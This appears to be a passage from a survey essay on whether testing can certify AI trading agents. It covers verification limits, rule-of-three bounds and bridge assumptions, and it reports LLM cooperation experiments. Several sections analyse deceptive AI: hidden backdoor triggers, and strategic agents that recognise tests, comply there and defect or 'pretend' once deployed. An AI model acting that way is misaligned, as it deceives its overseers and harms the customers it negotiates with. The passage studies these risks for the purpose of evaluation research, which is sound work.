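In each of these programs, a line of code makes the move depend on a condition, and the proof starts from that line. A language model has no such line, because it computes its next action from billions of weights set by training. A verifier would have to prove directly that this computation produces the required action for every relevant history. A FairBot that met a language model would almost certainly find no proof within its limit and would defect, even if the model was going to cooperate.

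Verifiers can do this for small networks. One method, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) tested it on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. The method certified up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive from 64% upwards, because the ranges had become too wide. Exact solvers avoid this problem, but their running time can grow exponentially with network size.

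Most language models are transformers, for which the theoretical results are worse. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study how hard it is to decide whether a transformer accepts any input at all. Whether any conversation would make an agent defect is a question of this kind. They construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number n, but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is more than 10³⁸ for n = 7. Under standard assumptions, any algorithm that decides the question for all transformers needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether two transformers behave identically is just as hard, so no efficient general method can confirm that an update left an agent's conduct unchanged.

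These results concern a simplified transformer that reads inputs of any length. A deployed model has a limited context window, so it will never receive an input of 10³⁸ symbols. The hard cases also depend on transformers that encode enormous counters, and it is unclear whether training produces such transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for subclasses that cannot encode such counters and may be easier to verify. They also describe transformers as still largely out of reach of the practical verification tools that have made progress on simpler networks.

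### Where recent papers overreach

Several papers draw much broader conclusions from these theorems. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* infers from the work of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably. This does not follow, because a computer that can run every program can also run tit-for-tat, whose next move anyone can predict. Undecidability is a property of a whole class of programs, and a particular program in that class may still be entirely predictable.

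*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) is more careful than its title suggests. Großmann uses the computational results to argue against general guarantees, but describes them as worst-case and accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. Selling valve housings under a few written rules could be such a case.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed finite system is safe, but demands a guarantee that holds across all possible finite systems, which no algorithm can give. A behavioral certificate doesn't need that guarantee, because it covers one specified version of an agent.

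The paper also proves that no general algorithm can predict whether a safety property will survive an agent's next self-modification. It concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, which goes too far. The supplier could retrain its language model every night, and the proof about shipments would still hold as long as the short tit-for-tat program controlled them. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as a loss of generality, but the loss seems small for a selling agent.

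Agarwal argues that no certification procedure can be sound (it never certifies a bad system), complete (it never rejects a good one) and fast at once. Any two of these are possible together. Sound certificates are therefore still possible, because a tester can give up completeness and answer "not established" when it finds no proof. Agarwal also acknowledges that the undecidability result does not cover deployed language models, because their context and precision are limited. Only the result about running time applies to them.

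Agarwal also argues that the known limit of finite test suites applies to every fast verifier. The example is a family of programs that output 1 when their input exceeds a threshold θ, which is required to be at most 0.05. Programs with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that tests no inputs in that range cannot distinguish them. But Agarwal's own definition gives the verifier the program, so the verifier can read θ directly and compare it with 0.05. The argument does apply to a tester who can only send inputs and observe outputs, as is usual when testing an agent built on another company's closed model.

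## What passing a finite number of tests implies

A tester who cannot read the selling agent's program, and has no grounds for assuming a small fault domain, can still run many negotiations, score each one as acceptable or as a failure, and use the number of failures to draw conclusions about later negotiations. To keep the statistics simple, we assume for now that the agent does not react to being tested and that it fails with the same unknown probability p in every negotiation.

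### The rule of three

A selling agent fails a negotiation if it invents a rival bid. If the probability of failure is p in each negotiation, the agent completes n independent negotiations without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the tester rules out every p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p not ruled out therefore satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the largest p not ruled out is about 3/n.

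A series of n patients with no adverse events is compatible with a risk of up to 3/n for the next patient. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some surgeons claimed series of operations with no deaths or even no complications.

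For the selling agent, 3,000 clean negotiations give an upper bound of 0.1%. If the agent then conducts a million negotiations, the bound still allows 1,000 invented bids. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to safety tests of AI models and gives the exact number of clean trials for each rate:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures still allowed in a million |
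|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 10 |

The 95% confidence behind these numbers describes the testing method, not any particular agent. An agent that fails in 0.1% of negotiations has a 5% chance of a clean record over 3,000 negotiations. A supplier could exploit this by submitting the same agent repeatedly, since after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have at least one clean record. The tester must therefore fix the number of negotiations in advance and count every attempt. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, similarly warn that a tester who chooses the acceptance rule after seeing results needs a separate calculation for that rule.

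An insurer setting a premium needs the expected failure rate rather than the bound, and a clean record alone does not determine it. If the insurer considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely before the test, 3,000 clean negotiations imply an expected 333 failures per million. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point meant to be neutral, gives 167. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) cites this disagreement as a reason to state openly what one knew before the test, and warns that a deliberately cautious bound may backfire in later calculations.

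Kaur nevertheless argues against dismissing clean records. Suppose an agent fails in either 1% or 0.5% of trials. A clean record of 520 trials multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by almost 14. If the two rates are instead 0.001% and 0.0005%, the same record changes the odds by less than 1%. The tests therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones.

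### Negotiations that resemble each other

The rule of three assumes that negotiations are independent, and 3,000 test negotiations rarely are. A tester might write 120 scenarios and run each in 25 wordings. An agent that behaves well in one wording will probably behave well in the others, so the later runs add less information than the first. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 negotiations are then equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur calls this a first approximation and prefers to model the dependence directly for the final report.

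The correction is larger for skilled human testers. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has completed one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or a different random seed.

Failures can cluster in use as well. An average failure rate of 0.1% over a million negotiations could mean 1,000 scattered incidents, or it could mean that the agent invents bids in every negotiation under a market condition that has a one in a thousand chance of occurring. Tests that all ran in the same week, at the same steel prices, would be closer to a single trial of that condition. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how much this matters with an attack that needs two successes, each with probability r. Both occur with probability r² if they are independent, but with probability r if they depend on the same hidden condition.

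They also study what a clean test record implies when an opponent keeps trying. Suppose a rival supplier's agent tries to draw the selling agent into fixing prices, which requires the selling agent to take four steps in order: answer a private message, reveal its lowest price, agree on a common price and then quote it. The tester sets up the start of each step ten times, and the selling agent refuses all forty times. If every refusal sends the rival back to the beginning, then with 97.5% confidence the rival can make at least 169 attempts before its chance of success might exceed 1%. If the selling agent's earlier concessions stay in place after a refusal, that number is only 10. The test record is the same in both cases, so a tester who wants to make a claim about persistent opponents has to know what the selling agent's scaffold retains after a refusal.

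### Histories the tester never reaches

These bounds hold in deployment only if real negotiations resemble the tests. Kaur notes that without an assumption linking the two, passing every test places no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment. Suppose every simulated buyer has several weeks of stock left, and the selling agent invents rival bids only when a buyer mentions that its production line is about to stop. The agent would pass any number of these tests. Its failure rate in deployment would depend on how often real buyers mention such a stoppage, which the tests do not measure.

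Deployment can also become less like the tests over time. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that deploying a powerful agent changes the environment it was tested in, because the other parties adapt. Buyers who notice that the selling agent concedes after a fifth refusal will start refusing five times. The agent then meets histories that were rare when the tester built the simulated buyers, even though its policy has not changed.

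Liu (2026), in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, turns this weakness into a general argument. It starts with a safe policy and constructs an unsafe one from it:

1. List every history that the tester's procedure can produce.
2. On each of them, let the unsafe policy act exactly as the safe policy does, with the same odds for each action.
3. Choose some histories that occur in use but are not on the list, and let the unsafe policy fail there.

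The safe and unsafe policies produce the same test records with the same probabilities, so the tester cannot certify the safe policy on that evidence without also certifying the unsafe one. Running more tests of the same kind or using better statistics doesn't help. This argument assumes that the agent could have had the unsafe policy, so it doesn't apply if the tester has good reason to exclude such policies.

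Liu shows that if the tester reaches the bad histories with a probability of only ε per episode, detection requires on the order of 1/ε episodes. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out the constants for a similar setting. The tester waits 1/ε episodes on average for the first bad history, and reaching one with 95% probability takes about 3/ε. The second figure is the rule of three again, with ε as the tester's chance of reaching a bad history instead of the agent's failure rate.

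Suppose desperate buyers appear in 0.01% of the tests but make up 5% of real customers. A tester who runs 3,000 negotiations has a 74% chance of never simulating a desperate buyer, and would need about 30,000 negotiations for a 95% chance of simulating at least one. If the agent lies to every desperate buyer but to no one else, it will lie 50,000 times in a million real negotiations, although 3,000 tests without a lie would seem to imply at most 1,000. Srivastava also proves a lower bound on the error of any estimate based on such tests. With these numbers, the bound implies that no statistical method can keep its average error below about 0.9 percentage points in every case.

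A tester who chooses scenarios deliberately can do much better, since desperate buyers are an obvious case to try. Srivastava therefore considers triggers that nobody could guess, scattered at random over a share ε of all inputs. Even a tester who adapts each question to the previous answers has a probability of at most mε of hitting such a trigger in m attempts. But on average, these triggers are just as rare in real use as in testing. They become dangerous when someone on the supplier's side knows where they are. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can build a trigger that only the holder of a secret can produce, and the supplier's order system could then attach it to every real inquiry. The agent would misbehave in all real negotiations, and a tester without the secret would have almost no chance of noticing. This would be deliberate fraud by the supplier, and questioning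 the agent further would be a poor way to detect it.

### Bridge assumptions

According to Liu, tests still help developers find faults and support estimates for situations like the tested ones. They can also support a certificate for use once a bridge assumption connects the tested histories to the untested ones. Liu describes several kinds of bridge assumption.

One option is to extend the tests until they cover the histories that occur in use. For the selling agent, the tester could replay real inquiries from the marketplace, including those from buyers in trouble. This still assumes that future inquiries will resemble the replayed ones.

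Another approach is to restrict the policies the agent could have. Agarwal's threshold programs illustrate this. Suppose the supplier's agent honors every order up to some value and may cheat on larger ones. Agarwal proves that for any n fixed test values, some required limit forces the tester to reject a range of good agents at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. With nine tests, that range is at least 5% of the scale. But this proof depends on choosing the limit after the tests. A tester who already knows that the agent must honor orders up to €50,000 needs only one test, at exactly that value. If the agent honors that order, the assumption of a single threshold implies that it honors every smaller one, so nearly all of the assurance comes from the assumption. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that without such a restriction, no fixed time limit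 or finite list of inputs makes the tests correct for every program.

Liu also allows trusted evidence that does not come from behavior, such as an inspection of the agent's program or internal computations. Srivastava calculates that about 385,000 samples from actual use are enough to guarantee that a probe of the model's internals estimates the failure rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. This assumes the probe is correct 90% of the time, both when the hidden condition is present and when it is absent. Fewer samples may be enough, but the method requires access to both the model and real negotiations, and a buyer normally has neither.

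A certificate could list these premises. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) partly does this by defining a certificate as a bound together with its assumptions and scope, with no claim outside that scope.

### Certifying a whole family of situations

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows how much structure is enough to draw conclusions about untested situations from tested ones. It covers two kinds of claim, those about averages and those about every case.

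A claim about average behavior might be that the agent takes 50% of the surplus on average, give or take two percentage points. For one marketplace with a known mix of buyers, about 4,600 independent negotiations establish this with 95% confidence, whatever the agent's policy. The number of negotiations needed grows with the inverse square of the margin of error, so halving the margin to one point takes four times as many.

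Suppose the certificate should cover twenty marketplaces. If each has buyers that appear nowhere else, Wu and colleagues prove that the tester cannot do much better than test all twenty separately. If the marketplaces contain similar buyers in different proportions, the tester can run one common set of negotiations and reweight the results. A kind of buyer that is twice as common in a marketplace as in the tests counts double for that marketplace. The number of tests needed then depends on how well a single mix of buyers can cover all the marketplaces. Wu and colleagues measure this with the χ²-radius, which is zero when all marketplaces have the same mix and grows as their mixes diverge.

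With four kinds of buyer, each tested equally often, the χ²-radius is at most three. Certification then needs at most four times as many tests as for a single marketplace, instead of twenty times as many, apart from a term that increases slowly with the number of marketplaces. The same limit of four would hold for a thousand marketplaces. Wu and colleagues extend the result to infinitely many marketplaces, as long as a finite list approximates each of them closely, and prove nearly matching lower bounds for most natural ways of testing.

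This is probably the most encouraging result available for behavioral certificates, because it can cover a claim about the average division of a surplus. But Wu and colleagues assume that the tester knows all the environments when designing the test, and that the agent stays fixed throughout. If a selling agent will meet new agents from other developers, nobody yet knows the mix of opponents it will face.

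The other kind of claim is a rule that must hold in every case, such as "the agent never invents a rival bid". Wu and colleagues prove that testing fails to certify such rules even for very simple programs. Their proof compares a program that never fails with one that fails on a single random block of consecutive inputs. Suppose each order is a 40-digit binary number, which allows about 1.1 trillion orders, and the faulty agent misbehaves on a block of 2,001 of them. A tester who tries 137 million orders has at most a 25% chance of hitting the block. If every test misses it, the two agents give identical records, and the tester can only guess which one was tested. The faulty program is almost as simple as the correct one, since it needs only two extra comparisons to check whether the order number is in the block.

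This is consistent with the rule of three. The faulty agent misbehaves on about two orders in a billion, so it does fail in fewer than 0.1% of randomly chosen orders. Passing the tests supports that bound but doesn't show that the agent never fails.

Even rules this strict become testable when the possible programs are limited enough. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones among certain binary digits of the input is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the tester knows that the program computes some parity function, a wrong one has less than a one in a million chance of passing tests on 20 random inputs. Nothing comparable is known about language models. Wu and colleagues expect their negative result to extend to neural networks, including transformers, but have not proved it.

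### When the agent takes the tests into account

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent has a fixed failure rate and that the difficulty is finding the failures. Kovařík and colleagues examine agents whose policy depends on the existence of the tests. They call such agents strategic, and note that this requires neither consciousness nor intent. In one of their examples, researchers bred digital organisms, measured how fast they multiplied in test episodes, and tried to remove those that multiplied too fast. The organisms evolved to multiply slowly in the test episodes and fast everywhere else. A supplier that keeps whichever version of its selling agent passes the tests and earns the most could get a similar result without planning it.

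Kovařík and colleagues model a coding assistant that complies by writing secure code or defects by adding a security flaw. A company runs 1,000 tests and will use the assistant 10,000 times if it never defects in a test. Before testing, the company sees a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to defect once in use. An aligned assistant always complies. The same model fits the selling agent if defecting means inventing a rival bid and failing a test means no marketplace admits the agent.

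In the naive calculation, a misaligned agent has a fixed 1% chance of defecting on each test, so it passes all 1,000 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean record then lowers the probability that the agent is misaligned from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. This apparently strong evidence depends on the assumed 1% rate. At a fixed rate of 0.1%, a misaligned agent would pass every test with probability 37%, and a clean record would leave a 27% chance that the agent is misaligned.

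A strategic agent that always recognizes tests can comply in all of them and defect in all 10,000 uses. A misaligned agent then passes with certainty, just as an aligned one does, so by Bayes' rule the odds that the agent is aligned stay at 50:50 after any number of tests. The one exception Kovařík and colleagues allow is that a test can still show that an agent is able to do something. For instance, a tester could learn that the selling agent can find a deal that suits both sides, but not whether it will look for one. A tester might well learn only this much from a standard benchmark with familiar product names and suspiciously round reservation prices, if the agent's model can recognize the benchmark.

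### Tests that look like real trade

The picture is much better if the agent cannot tell tests from use and does not remember having completed the tests. It then has to defect with the same probability p in both. If it gains 1 from each defection in use and nothing otherwise, it does best by maximizing its chance of passing times the expected number of later defections:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000 × p

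The agent's expected gain is highest when it defects with probability p = 1/1001 per use. At a higher rate it would be caught too often, and at a lower rate it would gain too little after passing. At p = 1/1001 it has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it defects about 10 times in 10,000 uses. The tests therefore probably catch the misaligned agent, and they limit how often it defects even if it passes. After 1,000 clean tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the defection rate, about three times the strategic agent's rate.

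The result changes sharply if compliance is also worth something to the agent. Kovařík and colleagues include the value of complying relative to defecting in their formula, and if that value exceeds 1/1001, the agent's best choice is never to defect. This is the normal case for a supplier. In the valve example, an honest deal at €45 earns the supplier €5 per housing. If an invented bid would raise that to €9, the honest deal is worth 5/9 of the dishonest one, and even a single test would make permanent honesty the best policy, because the agent would risk losing all future business. But this requires that the agent can never identify a test, that the tester notices every invented bid, and that one failure excludes the agent for good.

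Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyze a more general model of this type. They find that a tester who commits in advance to a testing procedure can screen out or restrain a misaligned AI to any desired degree by adding tests. If the tester cannot commit, testing helps only if the AI does not know whether it is being tested.

It is hard to keep a trading agent ignorant in this way. A deployed selling agent may remember fifty months of dealings with a customer, so the tester would have to invent a plausible history of that length. The agent may also have a search tool that lets it check whether the buyer's company exists.

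### Occasional clues

Between these extremes, most situations look the same in tests and in real use, but a few let the agent tell which it is in. Kovařík and colleagues analyze the simplest version, in which the agent sees either conclusive proof or nothing informative. A misaligned agent complies when it has proof of a test and defects when it has proof of real use. Without proof, its best policy depends on which kind of proof is more common. The first row below is their result for tests without clues, and the other two apply their model to invented proportions, again with 1,000 tests and an agent that gains only from defecting.

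| Clues | Best policy for a misaligned agent | Chance of passing | Defections in 10,000 uses, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Defect about once in 1,000 times | 37% | 10 |
| 1% of real negotiations contain proof that they are real | Defect only on seeing this proof | 100% | 100 |
| 99.9% of tests contain proof that they are tests | Defect unless it sees this proof | 37% | 10,000 |

The second row is the most troubling for a tester. The proof could be a confirmation from a real bank, which appears in a few real negotiations and which no tester can fake. The agent behaves perfectly until it sees one, so it passes every test and then defects ten times as often as an agent without clues. It would also pass 100,000 tests, since none of them would contain the confirmation. More tests strengthen the incentive to wait, because defecting without proof becomes riskier. With 1,000 tests, waiting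 is the best policy if proof appears in slightly more than one in 1,000 real negotiations. The profit from honest deals does not deter the agent either, because it risks nothing by defecting when it knows that the deal is real.

More tests do help in the third row. Nearly all tests contain a recognizable clue, so the absence of one suggests real use, and the agent defects whenever it sees none. But about one test in 1,000 lacks the clue, and an agent that defects in that test is caught. With 3,000 tests, the agent would do best to defect in only a third of the cases without a clue. Chen and colleagues likewise find that testing can still screen out misaligned AI systems that see clues partly revealing whether they are being tested. Testers should focus first on clues that confirm real use, which are less obvious than the artificial details that give away a test.

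In the model, the agent forgets each situation before the next one. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) raises the possibility that an agent with memory could combine clues that are far too weak to use alone. Suppose each message in a negotiation contains some detail that is 10% more likely in real trade than in a test. If the details are independent, fifty of them multiply the odds of real trade by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The agent could then distinguish real trade from a test more easily as a negotiation went on, so the later stages, where the stakes are often highest, would be the least reliable part of the test.

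### Hard bargaining and misconduct

In every version so far, the tester recognizes any defection it sees. Kovařík and colleagues then add a third action, called pretending, which stands for whatever benefits a misaligned agent most without any risk of detection. Pretending gains the agent more than complying but less than defecting, and the tester can't distinguish it from complying. A misaligned agent therefore never complies, because pretending is always better. Adding tests can reduce open defection but has no effect on pretending.

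For code, pretending might mean adding a flaw that looks like an honest mistake. Bargaining offers many more ways to pretend, because much of what harms the other side is legal and normal. The selling agent can open at €49.90 and concede very slowly. It can wait until the buyer's stock runs low, or mention only true facts that favor a high price. Even capturing nine tenths of the surplus does not prove misconduct, since the supplier may have instructed its agent to bargain hard, and a buyer with better alternatives would have gotten a better price from the same agent.

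Kaur points out that a failure rate is always relative to a scoring rule, which the tester has to choose. An agent could have no failures in 3,000 negotiations under a rule against inventing a rival bid, and several hundred under a rule against taking more than 80% of the surplus. Both results would be correct. But an agent can pretend in other ways without breaking the narrow rule, and the broad rule counts some skilled negotiating as failure.

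Passing is also weaker evidence of honesty if the scoring rule sometimes flags honest agents. Suppose an honest agent gets a figure wrong in one negotiation out of 1,000, and the tester scores this as an invented bid. The honest agent then has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, the same as the strategic agent that cannot recognize tests. Passing all of them would leave the odds between the two agents at 50:50, even though the tests look exactly like real trade.

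Kaur proposes measuring how well a procedure separates good agents from bad ones. The tester builds one reference agent known to bargain unfairly and another known to be acceptable, then records how often the procedure flags each. If it flags the unfair agent 90% of the time and the acceptable one 10% of the time, one clean result multiplies the odds in favor of "acceptable" by nine. If it flags the acceptable agent 85% of the time, the factor is only 1.5. It would be sensible to require this measurement for any bargaining test, but Kaur finds that AI laboratories almost never report the detection rate, even though they often build such reference models. The measured detection rate will be too high, however, if the agent under test recognizes tests and the reference agent does not.

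Kovařík and colleagues describe their models as basic illustrations rather than accurate descriptions of reality. The models omit the cost of testing and greatly simplify the tester's ability to recognize harm. They warn against mistaking a result about the model for a result about the world. For example, enough tests can make the harm as small as one likes when the agent cannot distinguish tests from real use, but not when it can pretend or can sometimes be certain that it is in use. They want richer models built for each application and checked against experiments with current systems. A model for bargaining would need at least a second strategic party, since the buyer's agent also adapts to what it learns about the seller.

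## Experiments with social dilemmas

To find out whether an agent returns cooperation, a tester can have it play a social dilemma, such as the monthly trade in valve housings. In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Because the tester sets the payoffs, they can calculate what a purely selfish player would do. Experiments of this kind have found large differences in how much models cooperate. These differences are hard to interpret because the experiments have also found that a single model can go from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating after a change that leaves the game itself the same.

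### Six models told to maximize their own points

Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to compare ways of getting agents to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without, and ran every match-up three times. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the valve example, they used three games:

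- In the public goods game, each of three players has one point and can keep it or pay it into a pot. The pot grows by half, and the players share it equally. A contributed point returns only half a point to the contributor, but everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. At equal prices, each earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Undercutting by a dollar beats matching the rival at every price above $2, so the only equilibrium is $2 each.
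- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over another $4, and a business owner decides, without seeing that choice, whether to share the returns. Both get $10 if the investor pays and the owner shares, and $4 if neither does.

The researchers left out the names of the games, replaced the actions with neutral labels and instructed each model to maximize its own points. They then rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. In single rounds, the average payoff was 0.07, and every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, almost always defected. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for the prisoner's dilemma with eight newer models.

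GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but not out of concern for the other player. In some transcripts, it correctly worked out that one action was always better, then randomized anyway to "stay unpredictable".

Defecting is the right answer to these prompts, so a model that strongly favors cooperation but does what its user asks would score the same as a model with no such leaning. The score of 0.07 is therefore good evidence that recent models understand the games and follow the instruction, but weak evidence about anything else.

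### Four mechanisms

A cooperation mechanism is an addition to a game that can make cooperation pay. Tewolde and colleagues tested four.

Repetition works as in the valve example, except that the agents see only the last three rounds. Under reputation, each agent meets a new partner every round and sees a record of that partner's recent moves. A fuller version of the record also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, so the agent can tell a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection.

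A mediator is a third party with publicly known rules to which players can delegate their move. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. A selfish player never does worse by delegating to this mediator. If the other player delegates, the player gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out. If the other player stays out, the mediator defects, which a selfish player would have done anyway.

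A contract adds enforceable payments. Suppose both players agree that anyone who cooperates collects 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each keeps 2. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 3 and pays 2, leaving 1, while the cooperator gets 0 from the game and 2 from the defector. Cooperating now yields 2 and defecting 1, whatever the other player does. In CoopEval, the agents had to invent the mediators and contracts themselves, with each agent proposing one and all of them voting on which to use.

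In theory, each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if all players prefer some outcome to an equilibrium of the single round, each mechanism has an equilibrium that produces the preferred outcome. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of further rounds, and the simpler reputation record gives a slightly weaker guarantee. The proofs all use a threat like grim trigger, with the single-round equilibrium as the punishment. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so experiments are needed to find out what models will do.

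The averages differ widely. In the table, the per-game averages of Tewolde and colleagues are on the same scale from 0 to 1:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
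| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Contracts probably do best because agents under a good contract don't need to predict what the others will do, and one well-designed proposal is often enough for the whole group. Mediators do worse mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator even after a proposal had won the vote.

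The failure of reputation is stranger. Models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with a partner who had no record, and a fuller record reduced cooperation further. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when future rounds were less likely, although a shorter future should weaken the incentive to protect one's reputation. The models in those tests weren't responding to the incentive in the theorem.

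The differences between games matter just as much for a certificate. A tester who used only the prisoner's dilemma would give repetition a score of 0.77, but the same six models scored 0.36 in the traveler's dilemma, which is closer to price competition between suppliers. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the prisoner's dilemma is easier because it is simple or appears often in training data. They caution that three runs per match-up are too few to draw conclusions about individual match-ups, so they rely on the aggregates.

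### When users switch to agents that earn more

The averages above treat all six models as equally common. In a real market, users would drop agents that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this with replicator dynamics, a standard description of evolution in which better-scoring types spread. Each model starts with one sixth of the population. At every step, its share is multiplied by e^(0.1 × payoff), where the payoff is the model's average against the current population, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to one. A model that earns one point more than another doubles its share relative to the other's in about seven steps. The simulation runs for 1,000 steps.

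Without a mechanism, this pressure lowers the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.02, because any model that sometimes cooperates becomes less common. It raises the average from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, and to about 1 with mediators or contracts. Once a mechanism makes cooperation beneficial, the models that handle the mechanism badly disappear.

A model's rank can change during a simulation. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started second best and finished second worst. Its early lead came at the expense of other players. Over the three runs it averaged 1.78 points in the mixed population, more than the 1.5 each player gets under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than it would have gotten if nobody had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts and Qwen3-30B as an occasional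 defector. As the weaker models lost share, Qwen3-30B's score fell even though its policy had not changed, presumably because groups in which it could profit this way became rare.

The simulation selects only among six existing models. It includes no agents built specifically to exploit the mechanism, and Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

### Hundreds of agents

Asking a language model for every move is too expensive for large populations. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead ask the model once for a complete strategy. The model reads the rules, describes a strategy in plain language and translates it into a short program that plays all the rounds. The prompt also sets an attitude, either collective (with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial") or selfish (with words such as "opportunistic").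 Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 programs.

Testers can examine such programs far more thoroughly than they can examine a language model. Willis and colleagues ran each program through every possible history of a four-player, seven-round game, 5,461 situations in all. At least for games of that size, this shows the program's complete policy, which an ordinary test cannot do.

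They then simulated 512 users who choose a model and an attitude. After each generation, every user compares earnings with one randomly chosen other user and may copy that user's choice. The probability of copying is 50% if both earned the same and rises to 73% if the other earned the maximum and the user the minimum. Besides a public goods game, the agents played a collective risk game, in which everyone loses a benefit unless half the group contributes, and a game with a shared resource that regrows unless players take too much. After 2,000 generations, the results depended heavily on group size:

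| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Welfare here ranges from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best). According to Willis and colleagues, small groups do better because some groups of four happen to consist entirely of cooperators, do very well and attract imitators, whereas a group of 64 almost never consists entirely of cooperators.

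The payoffs also help explain the collapse, at least in the public goods game. The pot always doubles, so a contributed point returns half a point to its owner in a group of four but only 1/32 of a point in a group of 64. The net loss per contributed point therefore nearly doubles, from 0.50 to 0.97. This means the collapse doesn't show that the models themselves behave worse in larger groups. It is still a realistic warning, since the individual return from contributing to many shared resources also shrinks as the group grows. The agents in this study were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they had none of the mechanisms that worked best in CoopEval.

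### The same game in other units and languages

If a test measures a disposition, changes that leave the strategic problem the same should not affect the result. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number is such a change, because it doesn't alter which action has the higher expected payoff. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The payoffs were penalties, which they multiplied by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They prompted the models in five languages and collected 200,000 decisions in total.

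| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

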